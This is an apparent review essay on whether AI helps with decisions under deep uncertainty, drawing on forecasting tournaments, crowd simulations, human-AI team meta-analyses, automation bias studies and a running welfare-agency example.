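The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that what a language model treats as true depends on what people have written most often, because it learns from trillions of words which ones tend to occur together. If a model trained in 1633 on everything published until then were asked whether the Earth goes round the sun, as Galileo believed, it would answer no, because so many books put the Earth at the centre. It also could not tell that Galileo's unpopular idea was right and that the popular astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe was wrong.

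Felin and Holweg then turn to belief in general, and argue that new knowledge often begins with a belief held more firmly than the data warrant, which rational people are supposed to avoid. They call this data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that people would never fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin agreed with him, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896. The Wright brothers still believed people could fly. They studied how birds bank and turn instead of how much they weigh, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. They used their theory to work out which data they needed, and had to produce much of it themselves.

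Felin and Holweg conclude that prediction from past data suits routine decisions, but that rare and important decisions need a theory of how to get from the present to a future nobody has seen. At the welfare agency, a model trained on old applications would predict next year's error rate from last year's. A caseworker might suspect that advice websites will soon publish the answers that avoid an investigation. She has no data on this, but her theory suggests an experiment in which the agency publishes its criteria in one office and checks whether the answers change.

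The example of flight is weaker than it looks, because LeConte and Kelvin also had theories. It shows that some people's theories were a better guide than the available data, but not that this happens often. Most educated people in 1633 would also have failed the Galileo test. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked flight as a case that suits their argument, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time.

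Their account of AI is also out of date. They wrote that language models could not reason or produce new knowledge, although they allowed in a footnote that later systems might. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and they can run experiments as well as predict text. Unlike a claim about 2040, however, a proof can be checked immediately, because a computer can go through it line by line. The objection is still serious for forecasts that have little past data behind them and cannot be tested soon.

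### Futures that nobody can compute

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, have a different reason for doubt. They write about entrepreneurs, and divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems. The welfare agency has its own version of each:

- Actor ignorance: the agency lacks relevant facts, such as how many applicants have income they did not declare.
- Practical indeterminism: some outcomes are still open, such as a ruling by judges who have not made up their minds.
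- Agentic novelty: people do things that nobody has done before, as when an applicant invents a new way to get past the system.
- Competitive recursion: each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so investigators change their questions, applicants change their answers, and investigators change their questions again.

More data can reduce ignorance but helps less with the other problems. Townsend and colleagues argue that in some of these areas AI meets computational irreducibility, which means that no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself does. If the contest between applicants and investigators is like this, the agency can find out how it ends only by letting it happen. In a related article, *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, Townsend, Hunt and Rady trace Knightian uncertainty to real indeterminism in the world combined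 with people's partial knowledge of it.

This argument applies equally to human forecasters. If no calculation can predict the outcome before the process unfolds, an experienced caseworker can't either. The argument is a reason to prefer plans that don't depend on forecasts, such as those developed through exploratory modelling, but not a reason to prefer human judgement over AI. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, are more hopeful about AI because they consider the whole decision process. They think it can help people notice problems, combine ideas into new options and model scenarios, all of which can be useful even when the final outcome is unpredictable.

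### A tournament of new ventures

A fair test of AI foresight needs questions whose answers cannot be in the training data. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended. Over three days, language models and people predicted which projects would raise the most, and the researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

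The language models and the human judges all received the same summaries, each about 500 words long. GPT-5 wrote the summaries from the campaign pages, leaving out the product's name, the name of the site and the money raised so far. Nineteen language models each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, which made 870 comparisons per model. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The 346 managers judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their answers into a single ranking. Three current or recent business students with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital also ranked all 30 projects. They worked on paper and on camera so that they could not use AI or search engines.

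The researchers then compared each ranking with the money the projects actually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
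| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model clearly beat the managers (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Its score probably also reflects some luck, because it was the highest of 19 models. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects without human participants. The correlations were somewhat lower, but the models that had done well the first time mostly did well again. Models with high scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, also tended to predict better, while scores on a test of broad knowledge had little relation to how well models predicted.

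The managers look much better on a measure closer to what an investor cares about. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects. The figure was 50% for the best investor and would be about 19% for random picks. Eleven of the models scored above 83%, and the others below 50%. However, this measure depends heavily on one campaign that raised $481,926, about two-fifths of the total for the top five by the researchers' figures.

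Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. The researchers merged finished rankings, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an investor discussed the projects with a model before deciding.

These results are hard to explain if a language model can only repeat what it has read, since nobody had written about the outcomes yet. But the models could draw on what people had written about many earlier crowdfunding campaigns and products, so in Knight's terms each project belonged to a group. Csaszar and colleagues accept this, and say that they tested how well AI evaluates ideas, which in this case came from other people. Felin and Holweg are mainly interested in where an idea like the aeroplane comes from, which a ranking of existing projects cannot show. A harder test would include some projects that most experts consider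 impossible.

### Forecasting contests and hurricanes

Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems compete to forecast public events, covers a much wider range of questions. Csaszar and colleagues cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that the combined forecasts of several language models on such questions rivalled those of elite groups of human forecasters.

Contests like these are some evidence that forecasters can give sensible probabilities for one-off events. Many of the questions are about events that will happen at most once, but a forecaster who answers hundreds of them builds up a record, and anyone can check whether the things she called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The welfare agency could reasonably ask a forecaster with a good record, human or AI, how likely the court is to rule against it by June.

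Hurricane forecasting is a much easier case for learning from the past. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model forecasts the paths and strength of storms, and its path forecasts were among the most accurate in the 2025 season.

Every hurricane obeys the same physics, meteorologists have decades of records, and within days they know whether a forecast was right. Unlike people, storms also don't react to forecasts. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight* that a forecast can fulfil itself by influencing officials, markets or public opinion. If a well-known bot predicted that the court would ban the agency's system, the agency might drop the system before any ruling, or more claimants might decide to sue. The bot's record on other questions would be a poor guide to its accuracy on this one, because its forecast could affect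 the outcome.

### Do questions that resolve within months test deep uncertainty?

Forecasting contests test one part of what an agency needs to make a decision under deep uncertainty. To set a date and a rule for deciding the answer, the question writer must already have thought of the event. Forecasters then supply only its probability, *p*(*s*) in the formula for expected value. They do not have to list the possible states, work out how the agency's choice would lead to an outcome, or decide how bad that outcome would be. A bot could win every contest without mentioning a development that would make the agency's plan fail.

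Short-term forecasts could still improve an adaptive plan. If a bot can predict successful appeals three months ahead, the agency gets an early warning that its signpost is approaching the trigger. But success over three months is weak evidence of success over thirty years, because there is more time for surprises and forecasters get no feedback along the way.

Longer reasoning may not help models with such questions either. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested seven language models on 45 items, including one-off forecasts, invented situations, ethical dilemmas and strategic problems. He varied how many reasoning steps the models wrote out before answering, and collected 7,875 responses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on the questions without a well-founded answer, but did no such harm on comparable questions with definite answers. He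 argues that when a model cannot distinguish its reliable inferences from its unreliable ones, each further step adds more noise than information. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, but the two most advanced systems showed only a tendency in that direction, and the two weakest showed no effect or the opposite one. Accuracy is also hard to define for ethical dilemmas, so the result is more convincing for the forecasts.

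Long-range forecasts can disagree, as they do about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main forecasts for RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey's median. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

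Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that are better than people at every task, and a change of wording could move answers by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Too few of these forecasts have come due to settle the matter by comparing track records, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty in RAND's sense.

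Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and not to plan around a single date, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider, for example if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI had largely automated more than half of AI research. Finally, they recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a particular policy would change the chance of an event, because an official who hears only that the chance is 20% learns little about what to do.

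Sarma and colleagues keep the forecasts because they think trends in computing power and investment contain real information about the near future. Their advice is sensible, but the signposts may be hard to observe. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their own research AI has automated, but the review acknowledges that competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the figures.

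### Turning people's descriptions into a model

Scenarios for a decision often go into a computer model, and turning what people say about a problem into equations takes a lot of work. Residents or benefit claimants may find it hard to take part. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model should write the first draft. The researchers give it a description of the problem in the participants' own words and take it through four stages:

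1. It turns the description into a list of variables, choices, goals and uncertainties.
2. It suggests how other groups might see the problem, with their own choices and goals.
3. It combines the views that the researchers select into one model.
4. It writes the model as a Python program for exploratory modelling.

People compare the results of the first three stages with a checklist, test the program, and ask for corrections where necessary.

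Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems. In one, a town profits from industry and farming that pollute a nearby lake. The pollution *X* changes each year as follows:

*X*(*t*+1) = *X*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *X*(*t*)^*q* / (1 + *X*(*t*)^*q*) − *b* × *X*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

The town adds pollution *a*(*t*) and nature adds *ε*(*t*). The lake removes a share *b* of its pollution but also recycles some of it, at a rate given by the fraction. Above a certain level, the recycling exceeds the removal and the damage becomes irreversible. The town has to choose *a*(*t*) without knowing *b* or *q*, so it does not know what that level is. The other problem concerned a wind-power company that bids in an electricity market without knowing its competitors' strategies.

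In both cases the language model produced an acceptable program after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a standard exercise with published code, so the model may have seen that code in training. Partly for that reason, the researchers chose the electricity problem, which earlier studies had programmed in different ways. They also tried giving the model only a short description of the electricity problem that left out many details.

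Even so, Pei and colleagues judged success by whether the language model arrived at a description they had already written. Under deep uncertainty, nobody has a correct description to compare with. They chose the Instant version partly because a slower one, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, kept adding components that their description did not contain. These additions were needless complications in their test, but in a real project one of them might be an uncertainty that everybody had missed.

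A language model might suggest that the welfare agency add advice websites or landlords waiting for their rent to its XLRM table. It could also suggest what claimants care about, but this is riskier because it may misjudge them, just as the non-claimants did in the study by Dong and colleagues. The agency would have to check the suggestions with real claimants.

### A stadium of simulated people

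Language models can also determine how the people in a simulation behave. In older crowd simulations, each person follows fixed rules, such as walking to the nearest exit. With a language model, a simulated person can instead read an announcement, misunderstand it, or decide to look for a friend first. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with the emergency planners of an American university, that simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony.

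Each simulated person has a short profile and belongs to a social group. When something changes around that person, such as a new announcement or a nearby threat, the system sends the language model the profile, recent events, the people and dangers close by, and a ranked list of reachable exits. The language model returns a destination, a reason, and sometimes a message to the rest of the group. An ordinary program then moves everyone, accounting for crowding and the spread of the danger. People whose situation has not changed carry on as before, without another call to the language model. This and the use of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, keep most rounds of the simulation to about a second.

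Planners can change the scenario while it runs, either with the mouse or by telling the system what they want. They can place police officers, coordinators, obstacles or exits on a map, start a fire, and rewrite the public announcement. They can click on a simulated person to read the reason for that person's last decision or ask further questions. They can also return to an earlier moment, try something else, and compare the two results.

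Li and colleagues tested the system with five emergency planners from the same university team, three of whom had given interviews during its design. Each planner worked through a tornado scenario with guidance and then planned alone for a gunman at the ceremony. The three who normally plan evacuations together also worked on the gunman scenario as a group. In the sessions on their own plans, the five created 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them. They usually tried something, looked at why it had gone wrong, and revised it. They seldom tested a finished plan.

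The most useful discovery came when a planner noticed simulated people with limited mobility crossing the whole stadium to reach a ramp. Only one exit was accessible under those conditions, which the team had never raised in its earlier tabletop exercises. In another run, the crowd ignored an announcement and kept moving towards an exit near a fire. The planner was frustrated at first, but then recognised he had assumed people would do as they were told.

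Li and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the planners would have found these problems another way. The problem with the ramp did not depend on realistic behaviour, and a careful look at a map of the exits might have revealed it. But the planners had been planning such events for years without noticing it, until they watched people trying to get out. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends simulation to AI regulators for a similar reason. He thinks it is useful for exposing side effects and the ways people adapt to a rule, but does not expect it to predict what will happen.

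### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Simulated people may respond somewhat like real ones, because language models have learned from an enormous amount of text about how people respond to things and may be able to predict responses to something new. The venture tournament offers indirect support, since the models predicted which project would raise more money, and that depended on the choices of real backers. But the models did not simulate individual backers. They also have far less text to learn from about what people do in the first minute of a shooting than about what people buy.

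Li and colleagues took some figures for movement and crowding from research and past incidents, but did not compare their simulated crowd with a real one. The planners expected the simulated people to scatter during the shooting, but they gathered in orderly formations. One planner questioned several of them and found that they were trying to reach agreement within their group before moving, which real people under fire are unlikely to do. Another planner complained that the simulated people's answers were too similar, and doubted that the stadium held 12,000 different characters.

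Similar answers are a serious problem if the planners want to know about unusual people, such as the few who run towards the danger. The similarity also makes the totals look more reliable than they are. All 12,278 simulated people depend on one language model, so if the model is wrong about how people react to a gunman, simulating more people repeats the mistake. The errors may also be larger for some groups than for others. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) reported that the decisions of simulated people reveal implicit biases in the language models behind them. If a welfare agency simulated how migrants respond to a fraud warning, the results might reflect the model's stereotypes more than migrants' actual behaviour.

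Li and colleagues say that WhatIf is not meant to produce forecasts or final recommendations. They list the remaining checks, including tests of whether the simulated people vary enough and how much the results change when planners alter their measures. They made the system fast by giving each simulated person little memory and consulting the language model as rarely as possible, and they suspect a trade-off between speed and realism.

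The venture tournament's method would give a stricter test. Before the welfare agency introduced a new form in one office, it could simulate applicants' reactions and register the results, including how much different groups would vary. A few months later, it could compare those results with what the real applicants did. Emergency planners can't run this test for a shooting, and can only compare their simulation with records of earlier shootings.

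## Do people decide better with these tools?

An accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision. A welfare agency might correctly predict which claimants will still be out of work in a year, yet have nothing useful to offer them. Its caseworkers might also ignore a good prediction or believe a bad one. To find out whether a tool helps, the agency has to compare the decisions caseworkers make using it with those they would have made without it.

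### From prediction to outcome

Prediction systems in public services have had very different effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an observational study in which Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout seemed to do little or nothing for pupils' success. Georgia State University ran a six-year randomised trial of an advising scheme guided by student data, and graduation rates rose by seven percentage points. In another large trial, some employment caseworkers saw a tool's suggestion of the best programme for each jobseeker, but they mostly ignored the suggestions, so the trial revealed little about their quality.

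People can follow good advice and still make a bad decision. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the left path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, but the tool only compared the paths. Benk and Sokol think research on AI advice is similarly limited, because it usually measures whether people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, and takes the goals and the options as given.

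### Good decisions and good luck

The agency may wait years to learn whether adopting its AI system was wise, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The outcome will also depend partly on luck, so it won't reliably show whether the agency chose sensibly.

Luck makes it hard to compare decision methods by their results. Suppose careful decisions turn out well 60% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. Researchers would have to follow nearly 400 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, but no agency adopts hundreds of AI systems.

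Many researchers therefore judge how people decided. The developers of RDM consider whether people state their goals, use the best available evidence, weigh the trade-offs, consider other points of view and follow rules that those affected accept as legitimate. Benk and Sokol also want to judge the process, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. Another difficulty is that the people who build a tool often share its designers' idea of a good process. If they count robust choices as good ones, a tool that encourages robust choices will pass the test.

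### Scenarios against forecasts

This difficulty affects the most direct experiment on tools for deep uncertainty. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a decision-support tool that encouraged them to explore many varied strategies. One group's version was built around scenarios and the other's around forecasts.

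The two groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the people with scenarios significantly more often chose ones that did well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because that group paid more attention to the worst futures.

The researchers had set out to test a slightly different idea, that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and more adaptive options. Earlier work had suggested this, according to the project description, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. The experiment gives the idea little support, since the groups' exploration was so similar, but it does show that the way a tool presents uncertainty can change what people choose.

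Whether they chose better depends on whether robustness is the right standard. People who focus on the worst case also won't always choose a robust strategy. In the welfare agency's original scores, keeping the caseworkers had the best worst-case result, but AI advice had the smallest regret.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Far more experiments have tested people who work with AI on tasks that researchers can score. To combine them, researchers convert each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

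*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *S*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *S* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages are about half a standard deviation apart.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI such as classifiers. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations made gains in creating content. Taken alone, the experiments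 from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

The shortfall was still there when the same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That last result could have meant that it was disappearing as AI improved. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and select the papers and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
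|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results, 106 experiments | 1,955 results, 420 papers |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone, so the evidence for the shortfall is much thinner than the total suggests. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The method also exaggerates the shortfall a little. The benchmark is the people's average or the AI's, whichever is higher, and chance affects both, so the benchmark tends to be too high when people and AI are about equally good. With 50 scores behind each average, this would add at most about 0.08 to the shortfall.

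The agents may have made mistakes too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI model, from a different company, checked another 30 per stage. It agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

People gained more from AI when they divided the work with it, and these teams also came closer to beating whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

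People using a tool sometimes do better than both people without it and the tool alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. Some saw a conventional ordering algorithm's recommendation, and others saw one from a language model that had consulted the algorithm. The people with the language model scored 0.534 on average. The better of the other group and the language model alone scored 0.484, about 10% less. The experiment used only three demand histories, but the difference was too large for chance variation among the participants to explain.

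Doctors gained much less in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and the half who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who could use it had much better advice available than they used. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the model was GPT-4, and a later trial with the same model found a modest improvement. More recent work suggests that doctors benefit more when they are trained to use AI or follow a diagnostic procedure designed for working with it.

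GPT-4 is far behind current models, and because Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, many of their results must also come from outdated systems. But stronger AI might not end the shortfall, which could grow if people keep overruling AI that is better than they are.

These experiments are least informative about decisions under deep uncertainty. Most used tasks with an agreed score, and an agency can leave such a task to either people or the AI, whichever does better on it. But an agency cannot test whether its directors or a language model would be better at deciding whether to adopt an AI system, because it will not see enough outcomes and the parties disagree about what counts as a good one. The nearest evidence is a 2021 experiment, mentioned in *Confirmation bias*, on three tasks with examples unlike those in the AI's training data. People working with the AI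 did no better than the AI alone, even though they might have been expected to make up for its weaknesses on such examples.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she accuses an honest applicant because the system flagged the form, even though the papers in front of her show nothing wrong. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks an obvious problem because the system did not flag it. The agency is more likely to hear about errors of commission, since the applicant may complain.

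*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column below gives the overall accuracy these figures imply for those 40 mammograms.

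| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The others rejected some of the right suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones. The percentages would probably differ in a clinic, because the setting was artificial and real products may make fewer mistakes. But the experiment gives a welfare agency good reason to doubt that a caseworker who reviews each flag will catch most of the system's errors.

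The evidence is mixed on whether people decide better when a system explains its advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Both findings may be right. If the AI is usually correct, an explanation that makes its advice more convincing will raise average scores but also make its errors harder to reject.

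Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs called cognitive forcing functions with 199 people. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. If an agency let its staff choose the software, they might well choose the version that protects claimants least.

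### Finding common ground

People who want different things often have to make decisions together under deep uncertainty. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help such groups, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

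More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' opinions also tended to move closer together. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public, though this was their own replication.

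The 56% preference for the system is a modest lead over the human mediators, although the system could serve far more groups at once. The participants also never talked to each other, whereas Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, thought people should reach agreement by giving each other reasons and answering them. People can also agree on a bad decision, especially since the system does not check facts.

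The welfare agency faces a further danger. Officials and claimants might all endorse a statement that the AI system must be "fast and fair" while disagreeing about how many weeks of waiting it would have to save to justify one false accusation. The statement would accurately describe what they agree on, but the council would still have to settle that disagreement.

### Help at every stage

Some management scholars think AI can help with more of a decision than the final choice. They think it can help people notice problems, create options and select one by modelling scenarios, and that it can also help them frame a problem with background information and run experiments faster.

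The evidence is uneven across these stages. The 2024 review found gains in content creation, which suggests that AI can help people develop options. The stadium planners noticed a missing accessible exit while using a simulation. The losses in the review were in decision tasks, which are closest to selection. This pattern fits the finding about divided work, and suggests that the agency might use AI to widen the list of options and test them, but keep it out of the final choice. However, help at each stage doesn't guarantee a better process overall, because a language model that frames the problem, proposes the options and writes the scenarios may make the same omission every time.

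### Premise governance

Jain has a proposal for bringing such omissions to light. In Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, the problem is that language models tend to agree with their users, so hidden assumptions go unchallenged until someone has acted on them. Jain's remedy, "premise governance", keeps a permanent record of the claims that justify an action. Each claim, or premise, has one of four labels: draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise is load-bearing if the choice of action depends on whether it is true. The main rule is:

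The system blocks action *a* unless every premise that *a* depends on is committed, or the expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk.

The language model can propose changes to the record, but a separate program checks whether the evidence meets the expert's standard before marking a premise as committed. This is meant to prevent the model's arguments from overriding that standard.

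In Jain's example, a physics teacher is about to move a student on to harder material because he scored 85% on drills about Newton's third law, above the target of 80%. But he cannot explain the law or apply it to a swimmer. The assistant labels the premise "drill scores show understanding" as contested and suggests a short test in which the student teaches the idea back and solves an unfamiliar problem. He fails, and the teacher changes her approach before he falls further behind.

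The expert and the assistant reframe a goal if they doubt it, investigate if they doubt a belief about cause and effect, and negotiate a new standard of evidence if they doubt the current one, as in the physics lesson. To avoid constant interruptions, the assistant should raise a doubt only when the answer could change the action and is worth the time it takes to get.

At the welfare agency, a plan for full automation might rest on the assumption that few successful appeals mean few errors. The assistant would mark this assumption as contested, because many claimants do not appeal, and suggest that staff recheck a random sample of rejections. Until staff did this, the agency could automate only by overriding the block and recording the override.

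Nobody knows yet whether people decide better with these tools. Jain offers the teaching example and some predictions, but no experiment. He expects people to decide faster with equally good outcomes, to wrongly accept or overrule advice less often, and to reopen settled questions less often. Researchers could test the second prediction by planting false premises in a task. The first is much harder to test, since Jain himself argues that outcomes are an unreliable guide to the quality of decisions under deep uncertainty.

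The rule also depends on who counts as the expert. Jain gives the expert control over the goals, the standards of evidence and the final commitment, and he leaves open how to represent irreconcilable conflicts between parties. At the agency, claimants could watch officials mark a premise as committed and have no way to object. The rule could also favour existing practice. If it blocks automation until someone has checked every important assumption, the caseworkers will carry on under unchecked assumptions.

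### Why agencies seldom use these methods

Agencies have made little use of even the older methods. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 case studies of RDM, adaptive pathways and similar methods in infrastructure, three-quarters of them about water. In about 80% of the cases, researchers were demonstrating a method rather than helping someone make a decision. The review did not check whether any of these exercises later influenced a decision.

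They found that the methods often fit badly with how organisations work. Agencies have procedures for proposing and approving options, and a strategy that looks robust in a model may be impossible under them. None of the case studies took this into account. The methods also demand a lot of time, money and concentration, so analysts usually apply them on behalf of decision-makers, who may not follow the results. About a third of the documents described stakeholders helping to shape the analysis, but none included a study of those stakeholders' goals and values. Only 3% counted future policy among the uncertainties.

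Planners in California have similar problems. In the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, levees protect farmland several metres below sea level. The Delta Independent Science Board (2026), which advises the state on the region, examined 18 planning documents from 2016 to 2023 and interviewed people who had written or might use the scenarios in them. None of the documents explored deep uncertainty. Five included worst-case scenarios, the type of scenario that influenced people's choices in the fishery experiment, and seven drew on the views of outsiders. Some potential users pointed out important omissions, which the planners could have learned about by involving them from the start.

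The Delta Independent Science Board's *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024) recommends these methods for decisions that are complex, costly and hard to reverse, rather than for every decision. It suggests that agencies start simply, for example by testing a preferred plan against a few extreme scenarios. It also observes that an organisation sometimes adopts a method because one enthusiastic person there understands it. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Gold, Schlumberger and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited use of the methods in water planning partly to resources being scattered and uncatalogued.

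Limited use also limits the evidence, which may in turn discourage agencies from using the tools. RDM's developers say the method has had some laboratory and field evaluations but needs many more. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) describes a pressing need, increased by the pandemic, to show that foresight tools work.

The board's simple stress test would be a practical tool to evaluate first. A government that approves dozens of similar local plans could choose at random which teams must test their plans against extreme scenarios before approval. Reviewers who did not know which teams had run the test could count the serious risks that each plan had missed. This would give some evidence within a year or two, though it would not show whether the plans succeed decades later.

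## Why do some hold that the main remedy is institutional?

Some critics expect even a well-tested tool to leave the hardest part of a decision undone, so better evidence about the tools would not end the dispute. Their five main arguments concern goals, scores, power, responsibility and the capacity of public bodies. A reader can accept some and reject others.

### Nobody has settled the goals

A calculation can rank options only by some standard of better and worse. If the parties disagree about the standard, an analyst can pick one for them but cannot show by calculation that it is the right one. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, applied this argument to social policy as a whole. They called social policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky and resistant to solution. They argued that a society with many groups has no undisputed public good and no objective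 definition of equity. They concluded that policies cannot be correct or false, and that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" without severe qualifications.

The people involved in a wicked problem also describe it differently, and often understand it only after someone has proposed a solution. At the welfare agency, the finance director may see fraud, the caseworkers a backlog, and the claimants an office that suspects them of lying. Each description suggests a different measure of success.

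Ji adds that people may not know their own goals when they choose. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for knowingly making a choice that will change the chooser, is hard to undo, and leaves behind a life not taken. Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, pointed out that people cannot fully know some experiences in advance, and that an experience may change the values they judge it by. Suppose a claimant of 45 must choose between training as a nurse and working in a warehouse. An AI system could estimate her chance of passing the nursing exams, but neither she nor the system could predict whether nursing would seem worthwhile to the person she would be after ten years of it.

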